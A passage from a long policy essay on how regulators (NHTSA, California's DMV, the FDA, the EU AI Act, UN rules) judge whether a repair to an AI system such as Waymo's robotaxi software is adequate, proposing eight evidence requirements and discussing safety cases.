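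In December 2023 the FTC went further with Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain that had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The FTC charged that the company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. The settlement banned Rite Aid from using the technology for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms or products developed from them. Rite Aid rejected the allegations, and the settlement needed a bankruptcy court's approval, according to Claims Journal's *Rite Aid Banned from Facial Recognition Tech Use For 5 Years* (2023).

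Rite Aid therefore couldn't keep the system running while it collected better pictures. The FTC's order also requires the company to stop using any similar system whose risks it can't control. The ban now has little practical effect, because Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025 after a second bankruptcy.

Both orders punished wrongful collection or unsafe use, not a failed repair. A regulator might find it hard to justify ordering a company to delete driving data it had collected lawfully. Deletion could even make a product less safe, because engineers need recordings of past failures to test the next version. Outsiders would also find it difficult to confirm that a company had deleted every copy, or to remove what its engineers had learned from the data.

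A less drastic option is to make companies share data about failures. This would help all fleet operators learn from one company's accident and reduce the advantage a company gets from its own data. But Hagiu and Wright show that compulsory sharing can leave customers worse off, because a smaller firm that expects to receive a larger rival's data has less reason to compete hard for customers now.

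### Liability for harm after a repair

Making a company pay for harm reduces its incentive to return a system to service too soon. Suppose an early return would earn the company $2 million, and a failed repair would do $50 million of harm. If the company had to pay for all the harm, an early return would make financial sense only if the chance of failure was below 4%. If it expected to pay only a fifth, because some victims wouldn't sue or couldn't prove their case, it would accept a chance of up to 20%.

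American law already treats harm before and after a repair somewhat differently. In federal courts, Rule 407 of the rules of evidence generally prevents an injured person from using a later repair to prove that the product was defective, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. The rule doesn't protect a maker in the same way when someone is hurt after the repair. That person can argue that the maker knew about the danger and put the product back into use without enough evidence that it was safe.

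Liability does little about near misses, such as Waymo's school-bus violations, because there are no injuries to pay for. It also does little to deter a company that is already close to bankruptcy.

Lawmakers could increase the damages for incidents that happen after a repair. In the example, multiplying those damages by five would bring the acceptable chance of failure back down to 4%. But if the higher damages applied only after a company had announced a repair, some companies would avoid announcing one, or describe it so vaguely that nobody could show it had failed.

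## What must a company prove to regulators today before a fix counts?

Liability makes a company pay after a repair has failed, but regulators can demand evidence before the product goes back into use. The amount they require varies widely. An American car maker can declare its fleet repaired without anyone's approval, while California can keep driverless cars off its roads until the maker satisfies officials. The FDA can approve a medical model's future retraining in advance. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for makers after a failure, and UN regulations govern car software updates in many countries outside the United States. The table also includes the Boeing 737 MAX's return to service. The airliner's repair did not involve AI, but it went through a much stricter procedure.

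| | Who has the burden of proof? | Does operation stop meanwhile? | What must the maker file? | Who checks the result in use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle recalls | NHTSA, if it doubts the remedy | Usually not | The defect, its risk, the remedy and a schedule, then progress reports | NHTSA, if it opens a recall query |
| California permits | The maker, once the DMV has imposed a restriction | Yes, as far as the restriction extends | Data on how it has dealt with the fault | The DMV, using police notices and makers' reports |
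| FDA change plans | The maker, before the FDA approves the plan | No | Planned changes, test methods, acceptance limits and risks | Mainly the maker |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | The maker, which often assesses itself | If the maker or an authority withdraws or disables the system | Incident reports, and a new assessment after a substantial modification | The maker and national authorities |
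| UN software update rules | The maker | Not automatically | Records of each update and its effect on approved systems | Approval authorities |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Yes, for the whole fleet | Design changes, safety analyses, flight tests and pilot training | The US aviation regulator |

### What an American recall report contains

American car makers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards and can sell them without the government's approval. NHTSA investigates later if something seems wrong. Recalls work in much the same way. *49 C.F.R. Part 573* gives a maker five working days to report a safety defect it finds. The public report must describe the defect, the vehicles affected, the main events that led to the decision, the remedy and a schedule for the recall, according to *NHTSA's Process for Issuing a Recall*. A rule in the Federal Register (2013) added a description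 of the risk.

Nothing on this list requires evidence that the remedy works. A maker doesn't have to file test results for the repaired software or report how often the failure happened before and after the update.

NHTSA's reply to Waymo's flood recall is mostly administrative. *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) acknowledges the recall, asks Waymo to check the details, and requires eight quarterly reports followed by three annual ones. These reports mainly track how many vehicles have received the remedy. GAO noted in 2011 that NHTSA relied largely on these completion rates to monitor recalls.

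A recall's completion rate measures how many of the vehicles have received the fix. That matters for a faulty airbag, because the hard part is getting millions of owners to visit a dealer. The rate is almost useless when a company owns its cars and can update them remotely. Waymo, for example, had finished its school-bus recall before filing it, but that didn't show whether the cars would stop for a school bus.

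A good reason not to require approval first is that known faults would stay in cars for longer while makers waited for officials to review every repair. The agency also has few people to review repairs. According to NHTSA's *Risk-Based Processes for Safety Defect Analysis and Management of Recalls* (2020), its defects office had just over 90 staff. In 2019 it oversaw 966 recalls and needed only 88 formal investigations, partly because makers often agreed to a recall after informal discussions. Even if all 88 had examined whether a remedy worked, that would be fewer than one for every ten recalls.

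### How a recall query tests the remedy

In a recall query, NHTSA examines whether a remedy was adequate, rather than whether cars have received it. The agency opens a query when complaints, incident reports or its own tests give it reason to doubt the remedy. It then requests the maker's records and analyses the later incidents. NHTSA may close the query, or press the maker to widen the recall or file a new one. If the maker refuses, the agency can hold a hearing and order it to do more.

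NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), the query into Tesla's Autopilot remedy, also examines why Tesla left out of the recall other updates it had sent to cars that appeared to address the same concerns. When software changes every few weeks, the version on the road may soon differ from the repair described in the recall report, and a later update could make a weak remedy look adequate. The same problem affects Waymo's school-bus record, because nobody outside the company knows what changed around March 2026.

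Recall queries depend on someone noticing the failures. NHTSA received 75,267 consumer complaints in 2019 and counts them among its main sources of information. An empty robotaxi has no driver to file a complaint, and people nearby may not know they can file one.

Investigations are also slow. Motor1 reported that auditors found 33 of 35 NHTSA investigations from 2018 to 2021 had missed the agency's own deadlines, which were 120 days for a preliminary investigation and a year for a full engineering analysis. NHTSA opened its query into Waymo's school-bus remedy almost 11 months after the company described it to the agency, and the cars stayed in service throughout.

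### California can restrict a permit

Driverless-car companies need a permit from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), so the state can keep their cars off the road while they gather evidence, a power that NHTSA doesn't routinely use. According to a California State Assembly paper, the DMV's only formal tool in 2023 was to suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and one collided with a fire engine that August, the DMV instead got Cruise to agree to halve its fleet.

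The California DMV adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026). Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, it can now limit the number of cars, the area, road type, weather or operating hours, or require a person in the car. It can impose these restrictions immediately if it finds an imminent hazard. The manufacturer then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

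The California DMV's order of 11 November 2026 bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, for both testing and passenger service (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The restriction stays in place until Waymo demonstrates that it has taken effective corrective action (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo must also provide enough evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations (ABC News, *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents*, 2026).

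That condition is broader than Waymo's June recall, which concerned only construction zones, so an update that handles one more kind of closure is less likely to satisfy it. Potter reports that Waymo can still test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so the order doesn't prevent the company from collecting evidence.

Waymo's cars returned to freeways much sooner last time. Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, reported on 30 July that they would be back within days, about six weeks after Waymo began installing its update. By early November they were driving into closed lanes again. This time the DMV has given no timetable for a decision, and it doesn't appear to have announced a decision by early December.

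Neither the regulation nor the condition specifies how much evidence is enough. To get a restriction lifted, a maker submits data to the DMV on how it has dealt with the fault, and the DMV must lift the restriction once satisfied. The rule doesn't set a test, number of miles or maximum failure rate. This lets officials adapt their demands to the failure, but they could also accept weak evidence, and outsiders can't tell in advance what would count as failing.

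### What California's mileage rules would detect

California is more specific about new permits. Most makers must test for at least 50,000 miles before their first commercial permit, and for 25,000 more before an expansion such as adding a new type of road. They must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. The DMV may ask outside experts to review it.

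The mileage alone can rule out only common failures. By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without a failure would support a failure rate below about one in 8,300 miles. At that rate, a fleet driving two million miles a week could fail about 240 times a week. The safety case therefore has to supply nearly all the evidence about rare failures.

The rules require a maker to file a new application for certain changes, including new areas, new vehicle models and an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. A new version of the driving software isn't on the list, so a maker can retrain its model and use it on roads the DMV has already approved without applying again. This keeps small repairs quick, but it would also have allowed an update like the one behind Waymo's school-bus violations, which didn't change where the cars could go.

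Another rule links the state permit to federal recalls. It lets the DMV immediately suspend vehicles that are subject to an open recall of their driving system. If "open" has its usual meaning of "not yet repaired", a maker can avoid suspension by installing an update before it files the recall, as Waymo did with the school-bus hotfix. This encourages makers to repair faults quickly, but also to call an update the final remedy before anyone knows whether it works.

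California has improved how it monitors driverless cars after a repair. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The maker must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer reports a danger. Makers also report each car's mileage every quarter, which makes it possible to calculate violations per mile. But the reports don't have to separate freeway miles from city miles, so they aren't enough on their own to calculate how often cars enter closed lanes per freeway mile. The DMV can request further details, including the software version involved in each incident.

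### The FDA can approve retraining in advance

Medical device makers usually need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve some future changes along with the device, under a predetermined change control plan. The agency issued final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024 and updated it in August 2025.

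A plan has three parts. The maker first describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining on images from new scanners. It then sets out how it will collect data, retrain and test the model, and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

Suppose a plan for an X-ray model requires a retrained version to find at least 92% of tumours on a held-out test and wrongly flag no more than 10% of healthy patients. If the new version finds 94% and wrongly flags 8%, the maker can release it without another application. If it finds only 91%, the maker can't release it under the plan. The maker set these limits beforehand, so it can't loosen them after a disappointing result.

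A company could still keep testing new versions until one passed. Suppose an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A good plan therefore has to limit how often the company can reuse its test data.

One early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps people without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for future changes, before the law formally provided for such plans. In a study of the original software, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and nearly all their scans were good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber. A retrained version might score better on stored images without helping a nurse take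 better ones. The maker would have to test it with people using the scanner to find out.

A plan can't make up for weak initial evidence. Critics of the FDA's requirements point out that makers can often get a device cleared without a prospective study of patients. If the original test didn't reliably measure benefit, a maker can pass it again after every update and still not know whether the device helps patients.

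Plans also suit routine improvements better than repairs after an unexpected accident, because they cover only changes the maker described in advance. If a model harms someone in a way nobody foresaw, the fix may fall outside the plan and need a new review.

### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act's rules on repairs apply to systems classed as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices. A maker with reason to think its system breaks the Act's requirements must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system also endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights, the maker must investigate the cause and inform the authorities.

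Makers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within 10 days if someone has died, and within two days for a widespread violation or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. They must then investigate and take corrective action. Until they have told the authorities, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. This rule is particularly relevant to retraining because if a company replaces a model straight after an accident and keeps no copy, investigators can't replay the accident with the version that failed.

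A repaired system needs a new assessment if the repair is a "substantial modification". A repair qualifies if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the maker did not plan for it in the original assessment and it affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the maker specified in advance and documented don't count. This exception resembles an FDA change plan, but for most stand-alone high-risk uses, the maker carries out the assessment itself. A company could therefore decide that its retraining was not a substantial modification, and no outside body would review that decision unless an authority investigated.

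Most of these duties were due to take effect in August 2026. Amendments agreed that year postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. So there is no record yet of how strictly authorities will judge a fix.

### UN rules on software updates

The AI Act's main duties don't apply directly to cars, which need approval under separate EU rules. Those rules draw on UN regulations that Japan, Britain and many other countries also use. UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, requires a car maker to have a system for managing software updates, which an approval authority must audit at least every three years. The maker has to record which software each vehicle runs and work out whether an update affects any approved system. If an update changes the approved characteristics of the steering, for example, the maker may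 need to have the approval extended before releasing it.

UN Regulation 156 provides a check before release that American recall law lacks. It doesn't cover Waymo's American fleet, because the United States doesn't take part in the UN system of mutual approvals. An audit of how a company manages updates also can't establish that a particular update will make its cars stop at closed lanes. In January 2026 a UN working party approved a draft global regulation for automated driving systems that would add more relevant evidence by combining a safety case with audits, tests and reports of incidents in use.

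### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had caused its flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The planes kept flying while Boeing worked on a software update, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, told airlines to remind pilots how to respond. An FAA analysis that December estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. On 10 March 2019, before the update was ready, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people.

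The FAA grounded the planes three days later and didn't lift the order until 18 November 2020. Boeing had to redesign the software so that it compared two sensors instead of relying on one and couldn't keep pushing the nose down. FAA pilots and engineers reviewed the changes and tested them in simulators and in flight, and regulators in other countries did their own reviews. Before a grounded plane could carry passengers again, its airline had to install the new software, alter some of the wiring, test the sensors and make a test flight without passengers. Pilots also needed new training, including simulator sessions.

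The grounding lasted 20 months and cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, including compensation to airlines and victims' families. A regulator could hardly demand as much after every software fault in a car. The repair was also easier to examine than a retrained model. Engineers had written the rules that moved the plane's tail, so they could list the conditions that would trigger those rules and test the response to a failed sensor. No such list exists for a learned driving model, so passing one set of closed-lane tests is weaker evidence of how it will handle the next closure.

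Even this procedure covered only part of the aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an almost new 737 MAX 9 in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The FAA grounded most planes of that model again, this time for about three weeks, while airlines inspected the panels.

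## What evidence should be required before a fix counts as adequate?

Boeing had to meet detailed requirements before the 737 MAX could carry passengers again. No regulator has set equally detailed requirements for a retrained driving model, but regulators and safety engineers have separately proposed most of what they would include. Together, their proposals amount to eight requirements.

1. The maker finds the cause and supports it with tests. After the Austin violations, NHTSA asked Waymo for the cause of each incident and for every related test it had run or planned.
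2. Until the evidence is in, the maker limits where or when the system runs. Koopman argued that Waymo should treat stopped school buses as outside its operating limits, avoid them where it can, and put safety drivers in cars that have to go near them.
3. The maker decides what failure rate will count as success before it sees any results. The FDA's change plans for medical AI already include limits of this kind.
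4. The maker tests the repair on held-out cases, including variants of the incident. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that companies can train on their safety tests by accident, through cut corners or poor data management.
5. The maker checks for regressions, as the Pentagon requires after changes to autonomous weapons.
6. The maker releases the repair gradually. Koopman and Wagner propose small pilot deployments, though they add that a pilot still needs evidence that the system is safe enough to run at that scale.
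7. Someone other than the maker counts the failures and the occasions on which they could have happened. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, raises the idea of putting cameras on school buses when robotaxis come to town.
8. The maker says in advance what result would make it roll back the repair or withdraw the system. Koopman suggests a points system like the one for human drivers, in which repeated dangerous violations would force a company to stop operating or to avoid the situation.

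Much of this list comes from Koopman, who also originated UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products (author's note in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, Koopman, 2024). He is a harsh critic of Waymo, but the FDA, NHTSA and the Pentagon ask for several of the same things.

The requirements determine when a maker may call a fault fixed and lift the interim limits, but they needn't delay the update itself. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* recommends weighing the risk of updating against the risk of not updating. So a promising repair for a dangerous fault may be worth installing after fairly quick tests, and the maker can keep the limits in place while it finds out whether the repair worked.

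### When to demand more

For a name-prediction feature, comparing the old and new versions on fresh names would be enough. The evidence should be stronger when a failure would be severe or irreversible, or would harm people who never agreed to the risk.

The more severe a failure is, the lower its rate should have to be before a fix counts as adequate. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in January 2026 that its cars handle "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", according to Education Week. Suppose 3,000 of those involve a stopped bus with its signals on. A limit of one violation per 2,000 encounters would allow 1.5 violations a week, and two weeks without a violation would be good evidence that the cars met it. A limit of one in 100,000 would allow about one violation per school year, but equally good evidence would require nearly three school years without a violation.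 Waymo would have to rely mostly on staged tests and simulation to show that its cars met the stricter limit.

When harm is irreversible, more of the evidence has to come before release. A hospital can learn a good deal by using a new sepsis model and watching its mistakes, because a doctor can overrule a false alert. That approach is less suitable for a self-driving car, because no one can reverse the harm after it hits a child.

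Consent matters even if a system reduces total harm. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed. If 100 people would otherwise have died, 20 of them pedestrians, 50 would die with the technology, 40 of them pedestrians. Koopman and Widen expect some people to object even though fewer people die, so they want makers to meet separate limits on who bears the risk as well as a limit on the total.

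People who bear a risk they didn't choose, or someone acting for them, should have a say in what counts as a successful fix. Austin's school district objected on its students' behalf, saying it couldn't let Waymo "continue endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix", according to Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem*. Koopman thinks Waymo should have to prove to school districts that its fix works, and that districts are justified in wanting to watch the tests.

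### Safety cases

Engineers can bring all this evidence together in a safety case, which California already requires for new driverless-car permits. The argument applies to a particular use in a particular setting, and divides a broad claim of safety into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. A safety case for driverless cars near school buses in Austin might include these claims:

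| Claim | Evidence that could support it |
|---|---|
| The car recognises a stopped bus with its signals on | Tests on held-out recordings of different buses, streets and weather |
| The car stays stopped until the signals go off | Simulations and staged tests with impatient traffic behind the car |
| A wrong answer from remote staff can't send the car past the bus | Tests in which the remote agent deliberately answers wrongly |
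| The company learns of every violation | A comparison of its own records with those of the bus cameras |

All four claims have to be true. Even if the November hotfix had done everything Waymo intended, Waymo would have had to revise its safety case after the remote agent's wrong answer on 12 January if that case relied on remote staff being right, or on the car ignoring them when they were wrong.

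UL 4600 sets goals for a safety case but doesn't prescribe how to design the car (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, 2020). AMLAS, a method developed by researchers at the University of York, gives more detailed instructions for the parts of a system that learn from data. It provides standard patterns for the argument and a process for gathering the evidence (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*). The method has six stages and produces 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies it to the machine-learning part of a pedestrian emergency braking system. That is a lot of work for just one of a driverless car's many components.

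### Reopening the argument after an incident

An incident can show that one claim in the safety case is false, and the update that follows can undermine others that were true, because their evidence came from the old version. If Waymo retrained the model that recognises buses, for example, it would need to repeat its earlier recognition tests and check any other part of the system that depends on that model.

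*Safety Case Templates* recommends reviewing and reissuing the safety case after each design change. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposes labelling the evidence so that a program can flag any that a change has made suspect, though the checks had not yet been built and tried. Such a tool could save engineers from searching a long document by hand, but it would miss any dependence that nobody had labelled.

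UL 4600 also requires companies to monitor safety performance indicators, such as the rate of near misses, and to act when one crosses its limit. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that no car should be on the road with an invalid safety argument, and that data from real driving should prompt revisions. By that standard, Waymo should have narrowed its safety claim or its cars' operations immediately once it knew the cars were passing school buses.

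Indicators can be faulty, so *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) proposes a second set to check whether the first is performing as expected. For instance, if Waymo's monitoring found two violations in a month when Austin's cameras found six, the company would know not to rely on a drop in its own count.

### How a safety case becomes paperwork

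A company can produce all the documents without making the system safer. Koopman and Widen note that UL 4600 leaves it to the creator of a safety case to define what "safe" means. They add that users of a standard who care mainly about compliance have a strong incentive to interpret its definitions in the cheapest way.

Suppose a company claims in its safety case that its car stops for every school bus with its signals on, and the car then passes one because it didn't recognise the signals. The company could change the claim to "the car stops whenever it recognises a school bus with its signals on". This would make the argument valid again without making the car any less dangerous.

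The best protection is to have someone outside the company try to prove its claims false, and to let them see the test data and add new cases. A regulator should also require the company to list every claim it has weakened since the last version. Otherwise, a reviewer might confirm that the argument is consistent without noticing that it no longer covers the accident.

### How Waymo's school-bus remedy measures up

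The table applies the eight requirements to Waymo's hotfix of November 2025 and the recall that followed.

| Requirement | Publicly known | Missing from public view | What only Waymo could supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested cause | Waymo says cars moved off to avoid blocking other vehicles | An explanation for cars that never stopped | Logs and replays of each incident |
| Interim limits | Waymo refused to suspend service at bus times | Any other limit around school buses | Any limits it imposed without announcing them |
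| Success threshold | Waymo said performance had "meaningfully improved" | A number, and the date Waymo chose it | Its internal criteria for releasing the repair |
| Held-out tests | Waymo reported "successful validation" | The cases and the results | The test cases, and proof that it hadn't trained on them |
| Regression check | The same release changed other behaviour around buses | A comparison of the old and new versions | Results for each case under both versions |
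| Gradual release | Waymo installed the hotfix in stages over 12 days | The results that allowed each expansion | Failures under each software version |
| Outside monitoring | Cameras on Austin's buses recorded violations | Violations per encounter | The number of encounters |
| Withdrawal trigger | Waymo announced none | A result that would have stopped service | Its internal rules for grounding cars |

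The only requirement the remedy clearly met, and only in part, was gradual release. Waymo may have met others privately, but its recall report gives no test results. NHTSA asked for most of the missing information in its letter of December 2025, including Waymo's criteria for assessing safety and its process for grounding its fleet. Waymo's answers were due on 20 January 2026, so the agency may have evidence that the public can't see. Whatever it received didn't settle the matter, because in November it closed its first investigation and opened the recall query, as Bot Mutiny reports.

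Waymo's comparison with human drivers doesn't supply the missing threshold. Before deciding on the recall, its internal safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses, and Peña said he was confident that Waymo's cars did better. Education Week gives a survey-based estimate of 42 million violations a year by American drivers. But a fair comparison would need the number of violations per encounter for people and for Waymo's cars.

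Waymo hasn't said whether it kept any of the recordings from the December session in Austin out of training. If it did, they could have provided a good held-out test, as long as it set aside whole buses, for example by training on five of the seven and testing on the other two. It would have had to separate the recordings by bus because two pictures of the same bus taken a second apart are nearly identical.

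### Would waiting for evidence cost lives?

If driverless cars are safer than human drivers, keeping them off the road may lead to more deaths. In 2017, Kalra and her RAND colleague David Groves compared road deaths if driverless cars went on sale once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with deaths if sales waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, releasing the cars when they are only slightly safer than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

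This is a strong argument against demanding perfection before allowing any driverless cars, but a much weaker one against restrictions aimed at one known fault. Koopman and Wagner also point out that the RAND model assumes everyone knows exactly how safe the cars are at release. After a failed repair, people are unsure how safe the cars are.

The added crash risk from a temporary restriction can be estimated. The IIHS figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 2.7 fewer police-reportable crashes per million miles than human drivers. Austin accounts for about 7% of Waymo's driverless miles. If suspending service at bus times had removed half of Austin's miles, then at two million miles a week nationally, it would have led to about one extra crash every five weeks, and most such crashes are minor. At the old rate, the cars would have illegally passed seven or eight school buses in the same period.

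People could reasonably disagree about that tradeoff. But the estimate assumes that Waymo's national advantage also held in Austin, where the IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was slightly higher than human drivers', though based on relatively little driving. Waymo could also have avoided only the streets where buses were stopping, which would have meant giving up far fewer miles. The case for delay would be weaker if a restriction removed most of a system's benefit, as turning off a useful sepsis model might.

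### Other objections

Koopman and Wagner accept that nobody can prove a very rare failure will never happen again. They imagine a company that uses 100 million miles of recorded driving to simulate ten billion miles, and tests its cars for another ten million miles. A particular hazard that occurs once every 100 million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings.

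One approach would let a company release its cars if practicable evidence gives a reasonable expectation of safety, provided the company monitors near misses and responds to them before anyone is hurt. It doesn't allow a low standard at release on the grounds that later updates will fix the bugs. The approach relies heavily on the company's safety culture. If the company's last repair failed, outsiders have less reason to trust that culture, so its next repair should come with tighter limits and more outside checks.

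Companies may also object that publishing evidence would reveal trade secrets, and some of it would, such as detailed test scenes or a model's design. NHTSA's procedure already lets a company file a confidential version and a public one with the secrets removed. The public version could include the software version, the success threshold, and the numbers of encounters and violations. Rivals might learn something from encounter counts about how busy Waymo's cars are, but quarterly totals would reveal little. An article from Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, argues that Waymo should be much more forthcoming about its incidents, including those with school buses.

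A stronger objection is that strict rules could discourage reporting. Waymo found the first event it linked to the recalled defect through its own monitoring, and that event hadn't led to a citation. If every such discovery led to a suspension, companies would have a reason to look less carefully. Regulators could reduce this incentive by being more lenient when a company reports a fault promptly and limits operations itself. They could reserve the heaviest penalties for concealment and for failures after a company has declared a repair complete. NHTSA can already seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million, from a company that doesn't answer its questions. Independent records, such as those from bus cameras, also make it harder for companies to benefit from not reporting faults.

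### When to narrow the use or withdraw the system

Sometimes a maker can't produce the evidence, however long it has. It may be unable to reproduce a severe failure, and so unable to test a repair. The inputs may lack information the system needs. Or there may be no independent record to judge the repair against, as with forecasts of crimes that victims often don't report. If the harm is serious, the maker then has to withdraw the system or restrict it to uses in which the failure can't happen or people can reliably catch it. The same applies if confirming a repair would expose people to more danger than they should have to accept, or if several repairs have already failed and the maker can't explain why.

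In the winter of 2025–26, the evidence on Waymo's school-bus problem supported keeping its cars away from school-bus stops at pick-up and drop-off times, but not taking them off Austin's streets at midnight. The case for restricting them around bus stops has weakened if, as Waymo says, its cars have received no citations since March. Waymo could strengthen its position by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars have encountered since then.

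Limiting a system's use helps only if its maker can enforce the limit. The timeline in Koopman's *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* shows that Waymo first restricted freeway driving in April 2026 and then switched to measures such as avoiding mapped construction zones. On 18 May seven cars entered a closed lane anyway. A freeway ban is easier to enforce, because a car can easily tell whether it is about to join a freeway, while a map can't include a closure that nobody has reported yet. Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again that autumn, after the company had put them back on freeways. Until Waymo has much better evidence for its next repair, the only remedy its record supports is to keep driverless cars off freeways.
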